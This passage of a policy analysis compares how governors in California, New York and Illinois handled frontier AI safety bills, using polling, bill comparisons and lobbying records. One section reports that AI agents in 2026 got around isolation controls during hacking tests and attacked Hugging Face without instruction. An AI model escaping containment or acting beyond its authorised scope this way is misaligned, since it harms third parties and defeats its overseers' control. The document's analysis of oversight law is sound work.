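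Its July survey also asked how a state representative's support for the bill would affect people's votes. Thirty-eight percent said they would be more likely to vote for the representative, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. Even these figures probably overstate the bill's importance to voters, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about it and were not thinking about housing or crime.

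If 1 percent of voters had chosen a candidate on this issue alone, and had split 62–25 like the September sample, supporting the bill would have brought a candidate a net gain of about 0.4 percentage points. A politician could reasonably care more about a large donor or a hostile newspaper editorial.

### A more worried public in 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under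 human control a high priority. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes its sample more trustworthy than the web panels behind most of the SB 1047 polls.

Voters also seemed willing to accept some trade-offs for safety. In a Quinnipiac University poll that same week, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But slower development is easy to accept for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, and the question didn't mention jobs or tax revenue.

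Salience is harder to measure, and the 2026 figures range from 1 percent to 56.

| Pollster | What respondents judged | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | AI | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Gallup | Data center construction | Extremely important to their vote | 30% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| NBC News | AI and data centers | A crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |

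These results are compatible. In AP-NORC's October poll, 85 percent put the economy among their most important issues, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care and 64 percent the war with Iran. With AI's 35 percent, these shares total 337 percent, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues. Cygnal, a Republican firm, seems to have made respondents choose between issues, and almost nobody chose AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents ranked AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

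The most striking figure, NBC's 56 percent, combines two subjects. A voter may worry about data centers because of electricity bills, water or noise and have no opinion on whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in its exit polls called AI data centers a major factor, but the question it describes was about the buildings, not AI safety. Much of NBC's 56 percent could therefore come from people who object mainly to construction.

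Opinions on AI development and on data centers can differ widely. In an October CNBC poll, nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). But the same group opposed having a data center within 10 miles of home by 40 percent to 29.

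In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 percent listed AI and data centers among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. No pollster asked the same question about AI's importance to voters in both 2024 and 2026, so it is unknown how much that importance grew. But it is hard to doubt that it grew, given that data centers were on the ballot in dozens of places in November 2026 and the side opposing development won all but one of those contests.

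Nearly all these polls are national, but the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, surveyed the California district of Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. It found that 56 percent of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. The group was campaigning against his bill, so its figure deserves the same caution as the sponsors' polls of 2024.

### Public opinion and the three readings

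The polls are strong evidence against one version of the unwillingness reading, that Californians did not want their state to restrain AI. Opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered supporters only when a pollster left the bill's purpose out of the question. The polls do not rule out a weaker version, in which voters agreed with the bill but would not have punished anyone for killing it.

That weaker version helps explain how Newsom could veto a popular bill, but not why he did. With so few votes at stake, he was free to follow donors, his worries about the state's economy or his own view of computing thresholds. The bill kept its lead after respondents heard the opposing arguments, which gives some support to the veto-player reading. The merits reading gets some support from the many people who were unsure about the Frontier Model Division, but neither finding shows what Newsom was thinking.

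Low salience also gives some reason to doubt that legislators voted for SB 1047 just to look good. If hardly any voters were following the bill, legislators had little to gain by trying to impress them, though organized supporters may have followed it more closely.

By late 2026, refusing to restrain AI was riskier with voters for a governor than it had been for Newsom in 2024, so Newsom's proposals from fall 2026 are weaker evidence of his private views.

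## What the same governor did in 2025 and 2026

Newsom signed a frontier AI law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and Democrats still controlled both chambers, so the differences between the bills give some idea of what Newsom had refused to accept in 2024. But by the end of 2026, he was asking for much of what SB 53 had left out.

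### What SB 53 kept and dropped

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise him on rules for frontier AI. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Until then, Wiener's SB 53 had contained only whistleblower protections and provisions for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Wiener then added safety duties for developers that drew on the group's recommendations.

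| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | More than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, publish a redacted copy | The same |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
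| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for a repeat, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
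| Whistleblowers, CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is the loss of the duty of care. Under SB 1047, a developer that had filed every document could still have lost in court if its safeguards were inadequate. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law mainly by failing to publish or report something, making false statements, or departing from its own safety plan. Since the developer decides what the plan promises, a cautious company with an ambitious plan can be held liable for more than a careless one with a vague plan.

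The penalties also shrank. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, SB 1047 allowed up to $20 million for a first violation that caused harm and $60 million for a repeat. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, though the attorney general doesn't have to show harm.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Large developers must summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The public can't obtain these summaries under California's open-records law.

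#### Who removed the audits

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, recounts that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the work, and the attorney general would have received the results. Legislators removed the clause before the bill reached Newsom. They also removed similar clauses from three other AI bills introduced in 2025, two on chatbots and one on health care.

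The committee explained that nobody had settled who was qualified to audit an AI system or what standards to apply. That is a real problem, and business groups had pressed legislators on it. But legislators may also have removed the audits because they expected Newsom to object. Either way, he never had to decide whether to accept an audit requirement for frontier models in 2025, so his signing of SB 53 doesn't show whether he would have.

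#### Votes and lobbying

The Senate gave SB 53, the milder bill, final approval by 29 votes to 8. SB 1047 had passed by the same 21-vote margin, 30 to 9. SB 53 met less opposition in the Assembly's privacy committee, which at one point passed it 10–0.

Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of SB 1047's three sponsors, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, but the developers fought it much less than they had SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August asking that California count companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. Both OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the law after he signed it.

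The largest developers had some reason to be satisfied with SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill and that its supporters had given up safety and liability provisions to get it passed. SB 53 is a poor test of whether Newsom would defy the industry, because the largest developers were no longer asking him to block it.

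### The computing threshold came back

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for sorting models by cost and computing power. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that exempts small companies from most duties, even if their models are dangerous. His other main objection was that SB 1047's rules didn't depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and SB 53's rules don't either.

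If Newsom had meant those objections as conditions for signing, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. His warning about a "false sense of security" applies at least as well to a law based on disclosure, since the public might assume that a published safety plan is a good one. His objection about ordinary uses is more consistent with signing SB 53, because a duty to publish a plan barely affects someone using a model to write emails, whereas a ban on release could take the model away from everybody.

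Newsom had also wanted rules that could keep up with the technology. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update one of them directly. SB 1047 would have been easier to update than the final SB 53, because state officials could have changed its thresholds by regulation.

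It is therefore hard to argue for the narrow version of the merits reading, in which Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of how it defined its models. In a broader version, which is still possible, he may have thought liability and a ban on release were too heavy for risks that were still uncertain, but a disclosure law was acceptable even with an imperfect threshold. However, developers most wanted to avoid liability and a ban on release, so the veto-player reading predicts the same two decisions.

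SB 53 counts against the strongest form of the view that California was unwilling to restrain frontier AI. The state enacted binding rules for frontier developers within a year of the veto, and New York later copied much of the law. One could still argue for a weaker form, that California accepted only rules that put very little burden on its leading industry.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. It would have barred companies from offering children chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversations. Technology companies lobbied hard against it. Newsom wrote that he shared the bill's aim but feared it could keep minors from using these products at all. His worry was reasonable, because no developer can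 guarantee what a chatbot will never produce, and "foreseeably capable" might describe nearly all of them. The same day, he signed SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might mistake it for a person, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. As with SB 1047 and SB 53, he vetoed a bill that would have kept risky products off the market and signed one that required disclosure and procedures.

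### Laws for auditors, but no audits

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating independent organizations that can verify the safety of AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, unregistered auditors may not check whether an AI company has the internal controls that state law requires.

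Both laws prepare for an audit requirement that California might adopt later, but neither makes a frontier developer hire an auditor. They also address an industry objection to such requirements. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, the Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and others said that auditors needed certification, clear standards and legal consequences for misconduct. When McNerney's bill proposed similar rules, TechNet opposed it anyway, arguing that California would add to a patchwork of conflicting state systems. The Chamber said it would oppose the bill unless he amended it.

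The Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7. Under the version before the Assembly committee in July, a seven-member commission would have written voluntary standards, and companies would not have become liable just for failing to meet them. The governor would have appointed five of the seven members. Encode, which had helped write SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, objected that this gave one branch of government too much influence. McNerney agreed to let the Assembly speaker and a Senate committee choose one member each.

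OpenAI announced its support for both bills the day Newsom signed them and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. It had not been registered as a supporter of SB 813 in July. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, remained opposed. Newsom was therefore willing to sign bills that trade associations opposed, but these laws imposed no direct costs on the developers that had fought SB 1047.

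### AI agents escape, and Newsom revives the shutdown clause

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure test environments and hacked into real companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after communicating and cooperating with one another.

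The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, but OpenAI's own account supports the main facts. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running its models with reduced safeguards to test their hacking abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

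These events exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but a cyberattack on a software company usually causes neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could argue that an escape during a hacking evaluation didn't qualify. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. They included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model, provided the event increased the risk of critical harm. The July escape would probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

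On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He wanted them to cover the following, according to Kuang:

- outside safety evaluators at AI companies
- independent verification of the safety plans that SB 53 requires
- a way to require a "kill switch"
- reports to the state on a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control

The order did not itself require any company to build a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out. The order also directed agencies to speed up work on the two auditing laws.

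The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites the escapes as background, along with apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons using AI products. It also repeats the veto message's count of leading AI companies based in California. In 2024, Newsom used that count to introduce his decision not to burden those companies. In the order, he placed it beside a claim that no state had acted more aggressively on AI safety, and wrote that regulation and growth were "fully compatible".

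Newsom named four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the federal government's AI Safety Institute. His office had already used the phrase "kill switch" in the headline of *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsom seems to have changed his mind before he appointed the advisers, who were working out how to require a kill switch more than whether to. Their recommendation of one is therefore weak evidence that experts persuaded him.

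### What the November report would restore

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California, it recommends the emergency shutdown power and minimum state safety standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check the companies' models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to prepare externally verified containment procedures for shutting down their own models.

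The report would therefore bring back two of the three main protections missing from SB 53, audits and shutdown, both in stronger form than in SB 1047. The governor's list of the report's proposals does not mention the third, liability.

The report is more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. It proposes that the state be able to cap such work once it creates a material risk of catastrophe, but adds, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session, a campaign for faster action, quotes that sentence on its website, *Newsom*, and disagrees, arguing that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

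The proposals address one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 but conflict with another. Standards for all developers would cover the smaller models he had complained the bill left out. This counts against the view that his complaint was a pretext, since critics who held that view had predicted he would be even less willing to support broader rules. However, mandatory testing during training would apply before anyone knows what a model will be used for, and in 2024 he had faulted the bill for ignoring how models would be used.

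### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The best argument that Newsom sincerely changed his mind is that the 2026 incidents happened during internal tests, when agents escaped before any customer had used them. Rules aimed at high-risk uses, which he seemed to prefer in 2024, would not have covered them. He had also complained in his veto message that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Two years later he had real cases to consider, and if he took that complaint seriously, he should have reconsidered.

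The timing suggests that the facts alone do not explain Newsom's change of position. The attack on Hugging Face was public knowledge by August. On 9 September Newsom signed the auditing laws and called for national regulation, and nine days later he ordered work on mandatory verification and a kill switch. In the weeks around these decisions, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, former colleagues agreed, and several industry leaders endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow development. Kuang described Newsom's change as a response to growing public alarm.

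This argument has limits. Legislators had finished the auditing bills before September, so Newsom could only accept or reject them as written. His staff may also have been drafting the order for weeks. But nothing in his earlier conduct suggests he was looking for a chance to go beyond SB 53. His previous order on AI, in March 2026, dealt mainly with how state agencies buy and use it.

Newsom's decisions on other AI issues also fit an explanation based on the public mood. In 2025 he vetoed a bill restricting how employers could use automated systems to discipline and fire people. In September 2026 he signed 13 bills to protect children from technology, as well as new protections for workers (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). General public anger at technology companies would be a reason to change the rules for managers and children's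 apps, while rogue agents in a laboratory would not. But he had signed some children's safety bills in earlier years too, and the new worker protections may restrict employers less than the bill he vetoed.

#### The industry had moved as well

Developers' demands had also changed. In March 2024, Anthropic favored independent testing but said it was not yet obvious what kind of testing regime would work. By June 2026, in an essay that the committee's analysis quotes at length, Amodei wanted regulation modeled on aviation. Models above a computing threshold would have to be tested by qualified outsiders for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, urged governments to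 "enact safety and security requirements."

Newsom could therefore propose mandatory testing in 2026 without the united opposition that an equivalent proposal would have met two years earlier, so his new position is weaker evidence that he was ready to defy the industry. But the industry had not written the report for him. Trade groups still opposed even the voluntary auditing system. Developers mostly wanted national rules, which would spare them from answering to a state that could order a shutdown on its own authority, and support for outside testing doesn't imply support for giving a state that power.

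It also fits poorly with the idea that Newsom simply does what donors want. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047 despite Anthropic's qualified support. A divided industry makes it easier for a governor to regulate, but he must also be willing to do so.

#### A future candidate

Critics blamed Newsom's ambitions for the 2024 veto, but those ambitions are less useful as an explanation because they could equally explain why he turned on the industry in 2026. By then he was widely expected to run for president in 2028, and his November announcement attacked Donald Trump by name for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, which reads like a campaign argument as well as a policy one.

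An explanation that fits both decisions equally well is hard to test. It predicts something only if we assume that donors mattered more than voters to an ambitious Democrat in 2024 and that this had reversed by 2026. Growing public concern makes that assumption plausible, but that concern would then explain most of the difference between the two decisions.

I think public alarm and the split among developers mattered most, because together they made strict rules much safer to propose. The incidents also gave Newsom a good reason to support such rules, and that reason may well have persuaded him. The three causes can't be cleanly separated, because the same escapes frightened voters, changed companies' positions and supplied the evidence. In the model of a governor whose ideal point shifts, any of the three could have shifted it far enough for him to sign, and an observer would see the same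 result.

The veto-player reading therefore remains reasonable, since it predicted that Newsom would refuse what the industry fought until the political risks changed. The broader merits reading also remains possible. Newsom signing a demanding frontier AI law that the leading developers were still fighting would have settled the matter, but that did not happen.

### The special session that Newsom did not call

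None of the November recommendations had become law by early December 2026. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). The order would let agencies begin administrative work on AI laws that he expected the legislature to pass within months. Such an order can prepare officials to enforce a duty, but it can't create the duty or give the state new powers over private companies.

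Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Senator Josh Becker had already proposed a bill on the "pacing" of AI development, and Senator McNerney had proposed safety standards with mandatory evaluations.

The legislature would almost certainly have to meet in special session for Newsom to sign any of these bills himself. The newly elected members take their seats on 7 December, and his term ends on 4 January. In a regular session, the state constitution bars legislators from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the chamber waives the delay. They normally could not act on a bill introduced on the first day until 7 January. The rule doesn't apply to special sessions.

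Newsom had raised the idea of a special session in mid-September. On 23 November he told the Sacramento Press Club, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He said he was ready to act if legislative leaders joined him, but Focal News noted that they had not publicly committed.

He didn't legally need legislative leaders' permission, because a California governor can call a special session alone and decide which subjects it covers. He can't make legislators pass anything, though, and a session that ended without a law would have embarrassed him. His remark suggests that leaders had been reluctant, but it is also convenient for a departing governor because it blames them for the delay. He caused part of the delay himself by setting the agencies' deadline for 16 November, two weeks before the old legislature's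 term ended.

If the leaders did hold back, this would be the clearest evidence so far for the unwillingness reading. In 2024, legislators could vote for SB 1047 and leave the governor to decide whether it became law. In late 2026 they had a governor who promised to sign, so a vote for strict rules would have had consequences. Members who had wanted credit for supporting regulation more than the regulation itself would likely be reluctant at that point.

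But there are more ordinary explanations. Many members had just left or were about to arrive, the available time fell over the holidays, and leaders may have seen little sense in rushing complicated bills for a governor with weeks left in office when his successor was also a Democrat. A refusal in the spring of 2027, with a willing governor and months to work, would be much stronger evidence.

That governor will be Xavier Becerra. In September, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (Kuang, 2026) reported that both he and his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, considered AI safety important but were unclear about what they would do. After winning in November, Becerra called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly with the legislature on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real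 shutdown authority".

This is a much firmer commitment than he gave as a candidate, and he made it when he would soon be able to carry it out. But his list left out the power to cap recursive self-improvement, and his spokesman did not immediately respond when asked about a special session.

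## How other governors treated AI bills that reached them

It is hard to tell from a single veto how much Newsom's decision depended on him personally rather than on his position as governor. Other governors soon faced similar choices. New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier models, and bills on other uses of AI reached the governors of New York and Virginia and nearly reached Connecticut's. If governors of different parties, in states with different industries, acted much as Newsom did, his own views and ambitions would explain less of what happened to SB 1047.

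### A near-unanimous vote in Albany

Two New York Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both chambers passed it on 12 June 2025, the Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Like SB 1047, the bill set its threshold by what developers spent on computing power, required safety plans, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

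The official transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025) gives some reason to discount the 58 votes for the RAISE Act. The bill came up in a rapid series, just after three bills about property tax exemptions in Nassau County. Only Gounardes spoke, briefly explaining his vote. Of 20 other bills in the same stretch of the session, nine passed unanimously and four drew a single no, but six drew between five and 18 noes, so senators were willing to vote against bills they disliked. Almost none disliked the RAISE Act enough to do so, but that doesn't mean 58 senators had thought hard about frontier AI.

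New York's procedure also made a yes vote less risky. After the legislature passes a bill, the governor can negotiate changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The governor then signs the original bill on the understanding that legislators will pass the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, does this routinely. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025) describes her spending the last weeks of that year negotiating such changes to several bills, including one to legalize physician-assisted death. A senator who voted for the RAISE Act in June could therefore expect Hochul to soften it before it took effect. California legislators had no such assurance about SB 1047, though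 some may have expected a veto.

Hochul also had an advantage in timing. The legislature did not deliver the bill to her until 9 December, almost six months after passing it, according to Open States' *S 6953*. If she had done nothing by the end of the year, the bill would have died by "pocket veto", according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In California, by contrast, SB 1047 would have become law if Newsom had done nothing.

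#### Why the same governor might sign in New York and veto in California

Chapter amendments can produce a law where there would otherwise be a veto. On the line from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules), a governor whose ideal is 3 vetoes a bill at 7 because she would rather have no law. If she can propose amendments, she offers to sign the bill in return for a law at 3. Legislators who want 7 have reason to accept, since they prefer 3 to no law, but they can also push for more, because she would sign anything up to 6 if the alternative were no law. The two sides should settle somewhere between 3 and 6, depending on which is more afraid of ending up with no law.

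Two governors with identical views could therefore end up with a veto in one state and a signed law in the other. Much of the difference between Newsom's veto in 2024 and Hochul's signature in 2025 may come from their states' procedures, so counting vetoes may be a poor way to judge a governor's willingness to restrain AI.

### What Hochul changed

Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the entire RAISE Act with nearly the exact text of California's SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) attributes this to people who had seen the proposal. At first she treated it as her best offer, and legislators refused it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They reached a compromise, and she signed the bill on 19 December.

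| | As passed in June 2025 | Hochul's first proposal | Law after the chapter amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for who is covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, as in SB 53 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety plan | Must contain reasonable protections against critical harm | Must describe the developer's general approach | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles risks |
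| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for a repeat | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

In 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* formally rewrote the act, repealing the entire original article and replacing it with a new one. The Senate passed the bill on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The bill also moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the stricter version may have been in force for about a week.

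The loss of the release ban matters most. The original bill would have barred a company from releasing a model if its own tests revealed an unreasonable risk. Under the final law, the company can release that model if it has published the required documents and followed its own plan. Hochul thus removed from the RAISE Act the kind of ban that SB 1047 had contained and Wiener had left out of SB 53.

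The switch from a spending test to a revenue test also exempts some companies from most of the duties. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup thought to do large training runs but with no revenue. City & State adds that the spending test would have covered companies from countries such as China, because those companies tend to have less revenue.

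A less visible change narrowed the range of incidents companies must report. A print of the bill from 3 June 2025, published by the New York State Senate, defined incidents about as broadly as SB 1047 had. The final law uses a narrower definition, much like the one in SB 53. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have met the earlier definition but probably not the later one.

Legislators did win some things that California lacks. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law, and the largest developers will pay for it. They must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so a future governor who wanted more disclosure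 could get some of it without a new law.

Gounardes told City & State that New York now had the strongest law in the country, while the San Francisco Public Press argued that it was nearly indistinguishable from California's. Both views are defensible. New York's law was somewhat stricter than SB 53, the only other frontier law at the time, but a developer that already complied with SB 53 did not have to change much. One source for Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* saw little difference between signing Hochul's first proposal and vetoing the bill. That goes too far even for the first proposal, which would have let New York's attorney general sue developers without waiting for California to act, though it is closer to the truth than the word "signed" suggests.

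### Did lobbyists get what they wanted?

NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied against the RAISE Act in the legislature and lost. They then pressed Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The veto-player reading predicts this sequence. Some opponents were the same as in California. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) names Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator as backers of the push for a veto.

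Requests for a veto began within days of the vote. On 17 June, Hedger (2025) wrote in *Veto Request*, on behalf of NetChoice, that the bill would add to a harmful patchwork of state rules and put liability on the wrong people. The same day, CCIA (2025), another trade association, complained that developers would be held responsible for uses of their products that they could not control.

Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. The group also spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. These sums are small for companies worth billions of dollars, and compared with the millions that a super PAC later spent against Bores. Some of the advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to Hochul, which shows that the group was trying to persuade her once the legislature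 had voted.

Hochul was raising money for her reelection at the time. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, reports that the investor Ron Conway, who had also opposed SB 1047, and Tech:NYC, a local industry group, had recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the bill held one too. Some of Dayen's sources, who were angry with her, accused her of letting the bill sit for months to collect money from both sides. The delay has a more ordinary explanation, since New York governors leave many bills until December.

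The supporters had less money but some sympathetic advocates. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), New York parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some of them had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media. Labor groups and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton also supported the bill, according to Transformer.

The case that lobbying mattered is stronger in New York than in California, because Hochul's proposal can be compared with what lobbyists requested. Tech:NYC publicly asked for California's framework, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), and Hochul proposed that framework. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody could compare what lobbyists had requested with what he would have accepted.

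Still, a governor might choose California's text for her own reasons. Companies can comply with two matching laws more easily than with two different ones, and by December SB 53 was the only American frontier law to copy. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes the two states as setting the country's rules in practice while Congress struggled to agree on any. Hochul signed eight days after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, when aligning with California may have looked useful.

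The lobbyists' success was also incomplete. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress wanted a veto and did not get one. Transformer's sources said that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, because the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. Either she was listening to other opponents, or she asked for more than she expected to get. Tech:NYC seemed content with the outcome. On the day she signed, it thanked her and called alignment with California a positive step (Tech:NYC, 2025).

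SB 53 probably both helped and hurt the RAISE Act. Transformer reported in October that insiders considered an outright veto unlikely now that California had a law, but the industry could also present SB 53 as the reasonable limit. A year earlier, Newsom had been choosing between SB 1047 and nothing, whereas Hochul could reject the strict parts of the RAISE Act and still say that she had regulated frontier AI.

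### Illinois keeps the audits

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, announced on the day of the House vote that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). He signed it on 6 July.

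The law is mostly similar to California's and New York's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The law also requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) identifies as the first such requirement in the country. An early version of California's SB 53 required yearly audits, but legislators dropped the requirement. The 3 June print of New York's RAISE Act also included it, but the sponsors removed it before the vote nine days later. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, a year after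 the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI with new safety measures act* (2026).

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and that Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction. TechNet objected to the audits, arguing that auditors lacked clear standards and certification. Trade groups had made the same argument in Sacramento.

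Pritzker therefore signed a requirement that a trade group opposed but the leading developers did not. His signature is a weak test of whether a governor will defy the industry. The bill is a better test of the claim that audits were unworkable, since Illinois legislators heard that objection and required audits anyway.

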